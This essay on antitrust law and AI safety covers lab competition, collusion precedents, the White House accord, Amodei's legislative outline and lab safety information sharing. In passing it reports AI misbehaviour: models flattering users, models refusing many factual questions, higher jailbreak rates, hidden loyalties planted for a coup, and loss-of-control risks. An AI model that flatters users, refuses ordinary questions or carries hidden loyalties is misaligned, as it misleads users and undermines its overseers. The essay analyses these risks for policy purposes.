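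Davidson and colleagues want labs to set rules against such uses, look for hidden loyalties and give several independent parties access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a plotter would have to corrupt several labs at once.

All this is a forecast, since no army has AI that could replace most of its soldiers and nobody has found a hidden loyalty of this kind in a deployed frontier model. Competition also protects against only part of the danger. Twenty labs that all sold obedient systems to a president who commands the army would serve that president as well as a monopoly would. Rivals of similar strength offer more protection against hidden loyalties and exclusive access, although each extra lab also adds a chief executive who could plant a loyalty. A single national AI project would have no such rivals.

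### Whether more developers make the world safer

The main reply to the antimonopoly view is that more labs mean more chances of a catastrophe. Suppose that each lab independently has a 1 percent chance each year of releasing something catastrophic. The yearly risk is 1 percent with one lab, 3.9 percent with four, and 9.6 percent with ten. The most careful labs can't bring the total down, because the least careful one is enough to cause the disaster. An essay in Lawfare adds that each lab may think itself more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going. The benefits of having more developers have to outweigh this added risk.

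Competition among AI suppliers removes single points of failure. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a medical diagnosis model that gives wrong but plausible answers. Normally a regulator or a competing product would reveal the mistake, but if only one firm could supply such a model during a pandemic, doctors everywhere would make the same misdiagnoses. They worry similarly about an army that relies on one model for everything from equipment design to automated responses.

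In a hypothetical example, a hundred hospitals use one AI model, which has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. If they split evenly among five models with the same chance of a flaw, the chance that all the hospitals fail together drops from 5 percent to about 3 in 10 million. But the chance that at least some of them fail rises to 23 percent, and the average number that fail is five either way. So diversity helps when a total failure is much worse than several partial ones, as it would be for hospitals in a pandemic or for an army. It increases the danger when one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a pathogen. The calculation also overstates the benefit of diversity because it assumes the models' flaws are independent, while labs that train on similar data with similar methods are likely to make similar mistakes.

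Rivals can also check one another's claims. Few outsiders know enough to contradict a lab that says its safeguards work or that some precaution is impossible, but a competitor does, and it has a commercial reason to speak up. This benefit probably comes mostly from the first two or three rivals, though, while an eleventh lab adds about as much risk as the tenth. The benefit also disappears if the rivals agree to keep quiet, so even someone who wants only a few labs has reason to distrust private agreements among them.

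Outside researchers' need for access to models is only a limited reason to prefer several AI labs to one. A university group that studies deception in models needs access to them, and a sole developer could refuse it or grant it only to friendly researchers. With several labs, the group can go to another one, but it will then learn about that lab's model, which may not be the one that most needs study. A law requiring access would work just as well with one lab as with ten.

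Defenders need strong models too. If criminals can use AI to find holes in a bank's software, the bank wants an equally good model to find them first, and a sole developer could overcharge the bank or cut it off. But the bank only needs access to the model, and one lab could sell that to every bank in the country. Equal access also doesn't always favor defenders. A bank can sometimes fix its software within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, so spreading strong biological models might help an attacker more than it helps doctors. However, no contract would give a sole developer's customers a comparable model to use against the developer itself if it attempted a coup.

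If most of the benefits come from the first few developers and each additional one adds risk, the best number would be a handful that don't collude, which is roughly what exists now. That conclusion depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, whose true value nobody knows, and on the assumption that it stays the same as developers are added. The racing models suggest that it often rises.

### When carmakers cooperated against clean air

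Two cases from the car industry are the best evidence that competitors allowed to work together on a public danger may agree to do less about it.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The federal government had encouraged the carmakers to develop antipollution devices together, and the suit alleged that they had used this cooperation to hold the devices back. Pop History Dig, a history website, dates the alleged conduct to 1953 to 1969. Time's *Autos* described the main allegations. From the 1963 models on, the companies fitted all cars with a "blow-by" device, which fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The government alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. Executives had also said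 that new exhaust controls for all 1966 models were "technologically impossible". The companies then installed them, but the suit alleged that they did so only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices.

The carmakers denied everything, and Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the joint work the government wanted. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The parties settled in 1969, before trial and without an admission of liability. States, cities and pollution-control districts objected, many of them because they wanted to sue for triple damages and an admission would have helped them. The judge approved the settlement but let them seek the grand jury's evidence by subpoena.

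The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court loosened these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which still prohibited agreements to delay installing devices or not to file individual statements with regulators, but expressly allowed lawful joint research. The modified judgment was to expire after five years.

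The European case has firmer findings. Diesel cars can clean nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills and so clean the exhaust better, but it takes up space. Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distances their cars could go between refills, and exchanged information on how much AdBlue they expected a car to use. The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, as the Commission's then competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), but they colluded to avoid competing on it.

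The fines totaled €875 million. Volkswagen paid €502.3 million, after a 45 percent reduction for cooperating with the investigation and 10 percent for settling. BMW paid €372.8 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The law firm Reed Smith explained in *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) that the Commission also took 20 percent off every fine because it had never before treated collusion over technical development as a cartel, in the same class as price fixing.

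BMW and Volkswagen disputed the harm. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW said that it had always built its tanks well above the sizes discussed and that the Commission had recognized this. Volkswagen told the motoring site WhichCar that nobody had put the talks into effect and that the real tanks were two to three times larger. The Commission could fine them without answering this point. EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reported that the Commission had found a restriction "by object", the European legal term for an agreement so likely to harm competition that the authority need not prove its effects.

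Neither case proves that the air got dirtier. The first ended without findings, and the plaintiffs in a later private suit over the same conduct, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, did not try to prove any specific delay. The cases do support the narrower claim that respectable engineers, meeting for legitimate reasons, ended up discussing how little they could all do. In the American case, the public's best evidence that the industry could do more came from outsiders. The labs are in a similar position whenever a regulator has to ask them what is technically feasible.

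The carmakers allegedly agreed to limit a safety feature, whereas the labs propose to limit the product and do more safety work. The most useful document for AI is therefore the competition department's account, in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), of the cooperation it left alone. The department did not pursue the carmakers' joint quality requirements for parts of the cleaning system because these were minimums, and each company could demand more. It also left alone their joint software for dosing AdBlue, since each company adapted it to its own cars. Companies could share data about future AdBlue demand, but only in anonymous, combined form.

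A shared minimum set of safety tests for AI models would resemble the joint quality requirements. An understanding that no lab will test more than the others, or advertise that it has, would resemble the tank sizes. A slowdown fits neither comparison neatly, because it restrains technical development, which is what the Commission punished, but for the opposite purpose. Daimler's immunity is also somewhat reassuring, because a lab that joined a secret agreement to skimp on safety would have a large financial reason to report it.

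### Whether AI tends toward monopoly anyway

If AI is a natural monopoly, a policy of keeping several rivals will fail unless the government keeps intervening. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

AI seems to be a natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. If training costs $1 billion, each answer costs one cent, and the public asks 100 billion questions, one firm can answer them all for $2 billion, or two cents an answer. Two firms that split the customers equally spend $1.5 billion each, or three cents an answer. If they then compete until the price falls to one cent, neither recovers its training costs, and one eventually leaves the market.

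User data are supposed to add to the leader's advantage. A company with a popular model trains on what its users type, which improves the model and attracts more users. Social networks grew in a somewhat similar way, because each person who joined made the service more useful to the rest.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the fixed cost matters only relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion, which leaves room for several firms. They also think the cost of catching up is low and falling. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek later trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure excludes the research behind it. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to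 a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. They argue that railroads would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

They give less weight to user data because labs now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Engineers have to build good problems for this, and more chat logs don't help them much. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models started flattering users. Customers' tastes also differ, with some preferring Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's, so one product is unlikely to suit everybody.

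The market so far supports Goldstein and Salib. Within about three years OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI could each plausibly claim to have the best model, and two of them were start-ups that overtook Google. OpenAI's price for its best public model fell from $10 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) in January 2025 to $1.25 that August. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* also finds rivalry, new entry and little sign that one company has won. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even if AI is a natural monopoly, the right response might be "nothing, at least for now", because the hope of temporary profits encourages innovation. Narechania and Sitaraman would answer that waiting lets the companies become too strong to regulate. But they wrote before reinforcement learning became so central and cheap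 Chinese models caught up so quickly, and the evidence on prices since then favors Goldstein and Salib.

However, prices are a poor measure of the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at profit margins of about 1 percent. Although these companies have no market power, Goldstein and Salib call them "immensely powerful". The fast followers they describe are about six months behind. That lag is short enough to keep prices down, but it would give a group with exclusive access to the strongest model six months to use it.

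The leading lab's advantage could also grow as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. That lab can use its best unreleased model for this work, but its rivals cannot buy it. A small lead in capability might then speed up the lab's research and become a larger one, even as older models get cheaper for everyone else.

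## The case for government limits in place of company agreements

Limiting how soon a leading lab may use its newest model for research could keep it from getting far ahead of its competitors. If the labs set that limit among themselves, it would be a horizontal agreement to slow innovation. Congress could instead set the same limit by law. Each lab could then obey it without agreeing to anything with the others, and the labs would still compete in every way the law didn't restrict. This would remove much of the conflict between antitrust and safety.

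Some of the labs' critics and some of their leaders now hold this view. Karpf, who doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, thinks regulation can redirect the market's incentives. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His reason was that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

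A law can also remove the need for labs to trust each other. In the invented game described earlier, two careful labs get 10 each, two careless labs get 4 each, and a lone careless lab gets 12 to its rival's 2. Suppose a regulator fines any careless lab 3. A lone careless lab now gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by being careful. Two careless labs get 1 each, less than the 2 either would get by switching to being careful. Each lab therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine has to be above 4 to have the same effect.

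### Orders, promises and encouragement

The Supreme Court explained the legal difference between government limits and private agreements in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Berkeley had capped rents, and landlords argued that the cap conflicted with the Sherman Act because they would have been guilty of price fixing if they had privately agreed on the same ceiling. The Court upheld the cap because the city had imposed it, and landlords do not conspire with one another merely by obeying a law.

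Voluntary standards give companies less antitrust protection than mandatory limits do. A lab can decide by itself to follow a government safety standard without making an agreement, but labs that promise each other to follow it have made one, even if a federal agency wrote every word. A court would then have to look at what they promised.

An order also shields companies from antitrust liability only for the conduct it requires. If a statute imposed a 60-day wait and the labs agreed to wait 120 days, they would have to defend the extra 60. In the AdBlue cartel, European carmakers agreed not to compete to clean emissions beyond the legal minimum. Enforcers would need to watch for similar agreements under an AI safety law, because a legal minimum makes it easy for rivals to agree not to go further. European law treats compulsion much as American law does. Article 101 does not apply to conduct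 that national law requires, but it does apply where the law merely encourages the conduct.

Companies are most likely to misjudge their legal position when officials encourage them to cooperate. In the 1930s the major oil companies in the Midwest bought up surplus gasoline to keep its price from falling, and later pointed out that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) the Supreme Court held that this was no defense, because Congress had set a procedure for getting immunity and the companies hadn't used it. AI labs would be in a similar position if a cabinet secretary urged them as a group to slow down and they agreed. That administration would find it awkward to prosecute them, but states and subscribers could still sue.

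### Asking for a law together

Rivals may lobby together for a rule that they could not lawfully adopt by agreement. This is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt competing truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to influence the making or enforcement of laws, even when the motive is to harm a competitor. In *Pennington* (1965), it applied the same reasoning to a miners' union and large coal companies that had allegedly lobbied executive officials for a minimum wage too high for small mines to pay.

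The labs could therefore draft a safety bill together, testify for it and pay for advertisements supporting it. They would lose their antitrust immunity if they pressured Congress by restraining competition themselves. In 1983 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the lawyers had broken antitrust law. Labs that agreed to withhold their next models until Congress passed a safety bill would be doing much the same.

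The protection may also fail when companies work through a private standards body. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with recruits who voted against plastic conduit. The steel makers argued that this was lobbying because many states copied the association's code into law, but the Court disagreed. If the labs ran a body that wrote tests for AI models, and governments adopted those tests, a rival could still challenge how the labs had written them.

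### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The accord is legally a set of promises, although it looks like a government measure.

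The companies promised four layers of controls, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A company first monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

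Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. He also praised the companies' "self-policing" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left open the possibility that the steps might eventually become law.

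Because rivals signed the accord, a plaintiff could probably call it an agreement under section 1, but would struggle to show that it harms competition. Each company is responsible for its own technology and remains free to choose its prices, its release dates and the size of its training runs. The controls are a minimum that any company may exceed, like the carmakers' joint quality requirements, which the European Commission did not challenge. The controls impose some costs, but the signatories were probably paying many of them already.

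The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write new standards as models become more capable, and these meetings could turn the accord into a restraint of trade. A meeting about how to detect a model that hides its abilities would raise little concern. But if the companies reached an understanding that none of them would release a model above a certain capability level, they would have restricted output, and Trump's signature on the accord would not protect them.

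The accord is legally safe largely because it does not restrict the race between labs. A lab with all four layers in place can still move as fast as it likes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as complete.

### Amodei's outline for a law

In November Amodei proposed legislation that has five elements and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Four of the elements go beyond what the accord asks for, and the labs would face very different legal risks if they adopted them by private agreement.

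| Element | What the law would require | The same rule as a private agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Little restraint, unless the labs also agree on what to leave out |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or a licensed outside body, with government power to block releases and training | Shared tests are usually defensible, but a shared veto over releases would be a serious restraint |
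| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders much like an employee's | Little restraint, unless evaluators carry plans from one lab to another |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help improve later ones | A limit on research, and so on the pace of innovation |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain capability levels without matching safety and security | An output restriction |

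A private veto would be dangerous because the companies on the testing body would be judging their competitors. A government tester can be biased too, but it doesn't sell a competing model. In the 1970s, the leading maker of a boiler safety device used a private standards body against a rival. One of its executives sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and helped to get a letter from the society implying that the rival's device was unsafe, which the company's sales staff then showed to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982.

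The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. During the wait, a lab could not use the new model to make later ones more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, so section 1 does not apply.

The delay would be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because the lab's researchers keep working with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting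 model, built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent. Amodei had hoped pacing would gain a year or two. The agency would have to use its power to lengthen the wait, or rely on the fifth element, to come close.

For the fifth element, Amodei chose capability thresholds over a cap on the computing power that labs use for research, while Lifland prefers a cap. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the outline, Parekh (2026) explains that thresholds reward a lab for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. Thresholds are also better for competition. The lab that finishes good safeguards first may release its model first, so labs compete on safety instead of saving money on it. Under a cap, a lab with excellent safeguards has to move at the same speed as one with poor ones. But an inspector can check whether a lab has stayed under a cap, whereas a threshold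 requires someone to judge whether the safeguards match the danger.

On the day Amodei published the outline, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards proved effective. According to Parekh, they specified neither a role for government nor a means of enforcement. If the labs adopted such limits by agreement, they would face the antitrust problem that Amodei's proposed law would avoid.

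### Whether governments can do the job

Congress may well be too slow. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and promise comprehensive AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate. Even if a law passed, an agency would have to hire experts and write rules. Amodei warned in September that a dangerous swarm of agents might be six to twelve months away, and a federal law would probably come later than that.

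States can move sooner. California and New York already have similar frontier AI laws, and Amodei wants any federal law to be a floor that states may build on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and would let federal law displace state rules only on the points it covers. But a state would have to set the limits itself. In *Midcal* (1980) the Supreme Court struck down a California system that required wine dealers to charge the prices producers chose, because the state enforced those prices without setting or reviewing them. If a state told the labs to agree on a pace and then enforced that pace, its law would have the same weakness.

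Meanwhile, each lab can act alone. Besides its 14-day wait, Anthropic has put off training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lifland estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

The labs could also capture the regulator. They know more than any agency, and would push for thresholds they already meet. Amodei's outline limits the damage by exempting companies far from the frontier, which spares most start-ups the cost of compliance until they get close. But antitrust law would give a start-up little help against a captured rule. A fifth lab could sue four labs that privately agreed on a threshold only they could meet. If the four instead persuaded Congress to enact that threshold, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect their lobbying, and the fifth could not sue them for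 obeying the law. Public hearings, published reasons and judicial review would have to provide the check that private suits provide now. Karpf's worry about companies that write their own rules is still a better argument against private agreements than against government limits, because labs making a private agreement have to persuade only each other.

A government could misuse the power to block a training run. It might punish a lab whose executives criticize the president, or approve a rival that has hired the president's friends. Officials who decide which models the public may have could also keep the strongest ones for themselves, which is close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), a group of advocates objected to the secrecy of the administration's voluntary system for reviewing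 frontier models, which gives the government priority access. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring risk is so young, but still prefers the government's judgment to the companies'. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less room for favoritism than a threshold does, since every lab would wait the same number of days.

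American limits on AI development would not bind Chinese labs. Amodei would slow those labs by other means: export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on remote use of data centers, better protection of model weights, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). By his account, American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so a domestic slowdown could last only that long before the lead was gone. Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small would take many years, would pause AI research now while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. A private agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese labs either, and companies have no power to make a treaty that would.

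## Sharing safety information between competing labs

Labs can warn each other about an attack without a treaty or statute. If Anthropic discovers a string of text that makes Claude explain how to grow a pathogen, it may well work on ChatGPT too, and OpenAI can fix the problem only if it knows. Anthropic gives up little by sharing the warning. Company lawyers still worry, because engineers discussing an attack can easily move on to how each company will respond and when its next model will be ready.

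How much a lab should worry depends on what it shares.

| Information | Value for safety | Danger to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and misuse reports | High, because one attack often works on several models and a banned user can move to another lab | Low, unless the labs agree on whom to ban |
| Incidents | High, because other labs may be about to make the same mistake | Low to moderate, since details can reveal research methods |
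| Test methods | High, because outsiders can then compare labs | Low, if every lab remains free to test more |
| Safeguard techniques | High | Low to moderate, since labs could stop trying to outdo each other |
| Test results on unreleased models | High if the model is dangerous, otherwise small | Moderate to high, since they show how strong a rival's next product is |
| Training plans | Moderate, mainly for labs that want to pace one another | High |
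| Release dates | Low | Very high |

Test results on unreleased models are hard to share without also revealing competitive information. Suppose a lab tells its rivals that its newest model is better than trained virologists at planning a dangerous experiment. The rivals would know to check their own models, which may be only months behind. They would also learn that a competitor has made a large advance and, since labs run such tests late in development, that a release is probably close. The lab could reveal less by sending the test and the warning through an intermediary that withholds the lab's name, but with so few labs, the others would probably guess which one it was.

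### When an exchange of information breaks the law

Rivals that exchange information can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act without agreeing on prices or output. A court may find that the agreement to exchange information is itself an unreasonable restraint of trade, or it may treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1920s help show which kinds of information sharing between competitors are legal. Hardwood producers sent their trade association a daily report of every sale, including the customer's name, and the association circulated the details along with warnings against overproduction. The Court ruled the plan illegal in 1921. Four years later it allowed makers of maple flooring to pool their figures, because their association circulated average costs and past sales without identifying anyone's customers, and made the statistics public.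 Buyers could use the flooring figures too, and no one could use them to predict what a particular rival would do.

Since 1978 courts have generally applied the rule of reason to exchanges of information, considering how concentrated the industry is and how current and specific the information is. Using an intermediary helps only if it removes the sensitive details. In 2001 a federal appeals court revived a suit against oil companies that had compared staff salaries through a consultant, partly because the figures were current and the employees couldn't see them. For many years the federal agencies told health-care companies that a survey was normally safe from antitrust challenge if an independent party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies took part, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data behind any figure. The agencies withdrew that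 advice in 2023.

Those conditions would suit a survey of AI salaries, but a report of an attack is nearly useless after three months. Attack reports don't contain information about prices or output, so courts have little reason to require labs to delay sharing them. Release dates remain sensitive until the release, however old the information is, but labs rarely need to share them for safety. European law is stricter about sharing future plans. The EU's highest court held in 2009 that a single meeting between rivals can be enough to infringe competition law.

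The remaining uncertainty matters because researchers have to ask a lawyer before they call a competitor. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by advisers to the sponsors of a bill on the subject, argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers make such calls freely. The agencies made the law less clear in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. A company that would rather not talk to its rivals has a reason to blame antitrust law, so the labs' complaints aren't conclusive evidence that the law is what prevents cooperation.

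### What the labs already share

Competing labs share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the six members agreed to share information on vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats to the models, and "capabilities of concern", which include helping to make biological weapons and acting autonomously. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, such as detecting threats, designing safety tests and planning for incidents. Members may use information about a rival's weakness to patch a model but not to help their sales teams.

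According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum used some of this material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. It reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but gives no figures and no example of an attack that a warning stopped. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member, though the Forum plans a trial with non-member companies.

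The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting to governments. It argues that companies will keep quiet about near misses if telling the group about one triggers a legal duty to report it. That is plausible, but the separation would also let six companies discuss a near miss without any regulator learning of it.

The most informative exchange so far took place outside the Forum. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards switched off, and both published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at refusing to reveal their confidential instructions, but that jailbreaks worked on them more often than on its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On one test of factual questions, the Claude models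 declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and were wrong more often.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When another AI system played users who wanted help with drug synthesis, biological weapons or terrorist attacks, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help than Claude. But Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, and o3 was the only model tested from either company that showed no tendency to flatter users or endorse their mistaken beliefs. A company has no commercial reason to praise a rival's product, so these favorable findings about o3 deserve more trust than a lab's report on itself.

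The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models carried little antitrust risk, since the models were already on sale and the results were public. The findings were limited because each lab chose its own tests, which may have suited its own models, and because OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time they appeared. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service. It had promised to keep access open for safety tests, so the two companies could still cooperate on safety despite the dispute.

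### How nuclear operators did it

American nuclear utilities have shared safety information for much longer, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It also circulates lessons from incidents and grades the plants. It has discussed the grades with the utilities' chief executives as a group but kept them from the public. The industry's insurer has used the grades in setting premiums.

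The average American reactor had more than seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the same accident. The regulator's presence also gave the institute much of its influence. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute had pressed managers about poor operations for years with little success, and the plant changed only after the Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut it down in 1987.

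Most utilities sold electricity at regulated prices in territories where they had no competitors, so they lost nothing by teaching each other, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers. But companies in both industries have reason to fear that one company's accident will lead to regulation of every company, which is probably the best commercial reason for labs to share information about incidents.

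### Cooperation against distillation

Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but they object when outsiders do it without permission. These outsiders open many accounts, often under false names, send a model huge numbers of carefully chosen questions, and train their own model on the replies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar disclosures. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has since said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3.

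If a Chinese company spreads such a campaign evenly over 3,000 accounts at three American labs, each lab sees only 1,000 of them, and when one lab closes an account, the company can open another at a different lab the same day. The labs could compare network addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts. Hashes are scrambled codes that let two labs discover they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

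In June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, quoted by Just Security, Forum director Chris Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made members wary of comparing notes on how to spot distillers and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. A vendor's blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already sharing detection methods through the Forum. Both claims could be right if the companies compare ways of spotting suspicious accounts but avoid discussing what to do about them.

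A lab may close a customer's account on its own, but if three labs agree not to serve that customer, a plaintiff can call the agreement a group boycott, which courts have sometimes condemned under the per se rule. Labs might want to sell a new model only to trusted buyers for its first few months to prevent distillation. That would work only if every lab with a comparable model did the same, and an agreement to do so would look like an output restriction.

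### The July 2026 bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to remove these obstacles, and two representatives introduced it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies to six "covered" risks:

- a hostile country (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distills, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
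- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health;
- people lose much of their ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- a model is open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

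The list covers misuse and loss of control thoroughly but omits the danger that a company or an American official might use AI to seize power.

The bill has two exemptions. The first lets two or more organizations exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, about a covered risk. The second lets them agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before carrying out the restriction, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that specifies the risk and the restriction's scope. Both exemptions require an "exclusive" purpose, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the conduct serves other ends.

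Anyone outside the federal government could use the exemptions, including start-ups, universities and state agencies, because the bill borrows the broad term "non-Federal entity" from an earlier statute. The exemptions would also apply to state antitrust statutes, because the bill borrows a definition of antitrust law that includes them. They would not affect European or British law, so a lab with customers in Paris would still need legal advice there.

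Several conditions limit the protection. An organization that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The information exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. A company that invokes either exemption has to prove, as a defense, that it acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. Subscribers could therefore still sue over a coordinated delay, and the labs might spend years in litigation before a jury accepted their account of their motives.

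The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop sincere cooperation by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. A pause might do so if it let a more reckless developer take the lead.

The weakest safeguard is the notice to the Justice Department. The department doesn't have to respond, and the labs don't have to wait for an answer. The bill also exempts the notice from public disclosure, so subscribers may not learn that an agreement exists, even though they keep their right to sue over conduct outside the exemptions. A short public summary without the technical details would fix much of this.

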